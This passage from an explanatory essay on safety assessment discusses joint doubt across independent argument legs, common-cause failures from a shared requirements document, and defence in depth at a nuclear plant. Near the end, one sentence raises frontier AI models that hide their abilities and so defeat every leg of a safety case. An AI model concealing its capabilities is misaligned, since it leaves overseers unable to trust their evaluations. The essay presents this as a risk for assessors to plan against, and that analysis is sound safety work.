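The conclusion about extra legs changes most, and it depends on which legs relied on the document. If one of the three didn't, the joint doubt would be between 0.17% and 0.45%, depending on which one. Strengthening that separate leg would be well worth the effort, since halving its doubt would halve the joint doubt. So an assessor should find out what each leg relies on before spending time on percentages.

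### When would the numbers mislead?

Multiplying the doubts together without a common-cause term gives the most dangerous figure. A manager who sees "0.1%" cannot tell that it depends on three teams not having used the same document.

Including the term doesn't always help. Suppose a regulator requires a joint doubt below 1%. The three-leg case passes only if the shared doubt is below about 0.93%. One assessor might reasonably choose 0.5% and another 2%, and experts can be so badly calibrated that there may be no way to settle which is right. The verdict would then look precise but depend on a guess. With a requirement of 6%, or of 0.05%, the verdict would be the same for every row of the table, and the assessor could rely on it.

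Numbers can also make a useful layer look dispensable. Dropping the code analysis raises the joint doubt only from 2.04% to 2.24%, which might seem acceptable if it saves a team's salary. But if the analysts had worked from their own study of the plant, dropping their leg would raise the joint doubt from 0.45% to 2.24%, five times as high. The IAEA group does not let one level excuse the absence of another, which protects against this sort of mistake but also means paying for some layers that add little.

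A calculation covers only the shared causes that someone has thought of. If the proof tool and the test equipment depended on the same faulty compiler, the 2% for the document wouldn't include that fault. Assuming that the software fails also covers causes nobody has thought of, because the assumption doesn't depend on why it fails. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty and says that engineers use more diversity as the uncertainty or the consequences of failure grow.

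### When is a rule safer?

A rule is safer when designers can add a separate backup. Suppose the plant has a simple hardwired system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and its designers didn't use the doubtful document. The chance of both systems failing is then at most 1 in 1,000, even if the software never works. Without the backup, a 2.04% doubt about the software could add about 2 in 100 to the chance of failure. To reduce that contribution to 1 in 1,000, the joint doubt would have to be 0.1%, which the three legs would give only if they were independent.

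Independent levels of defence may not be feasible for some failures. The IAEA group gives the example of a reactor's pressure vessel suddenly breaking. Engineers instead choose better materials, inspect the vessel regularly and add safety margins. Assuming that the vessel fails wouldn't help them, because the plant might not cope, so they have to argue that the failure is extremely unlikely and decide how far to trust that argument. Developers of frontier AI face a similar problem if one cause, such as a model that hides its abilities, could defeat every leg and they have no separate safeguard.

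In such cases, a range stated with its main assumption is more useful than a single figure. For the three-leg case, an assessor could report a joint doubt of 0.1% to 5%, depending almost entirely on how likely the requirements document is to be wrong. A decision-maker could then see that the requirements document should be checked next, which they could not tell from "2.04%" alone.
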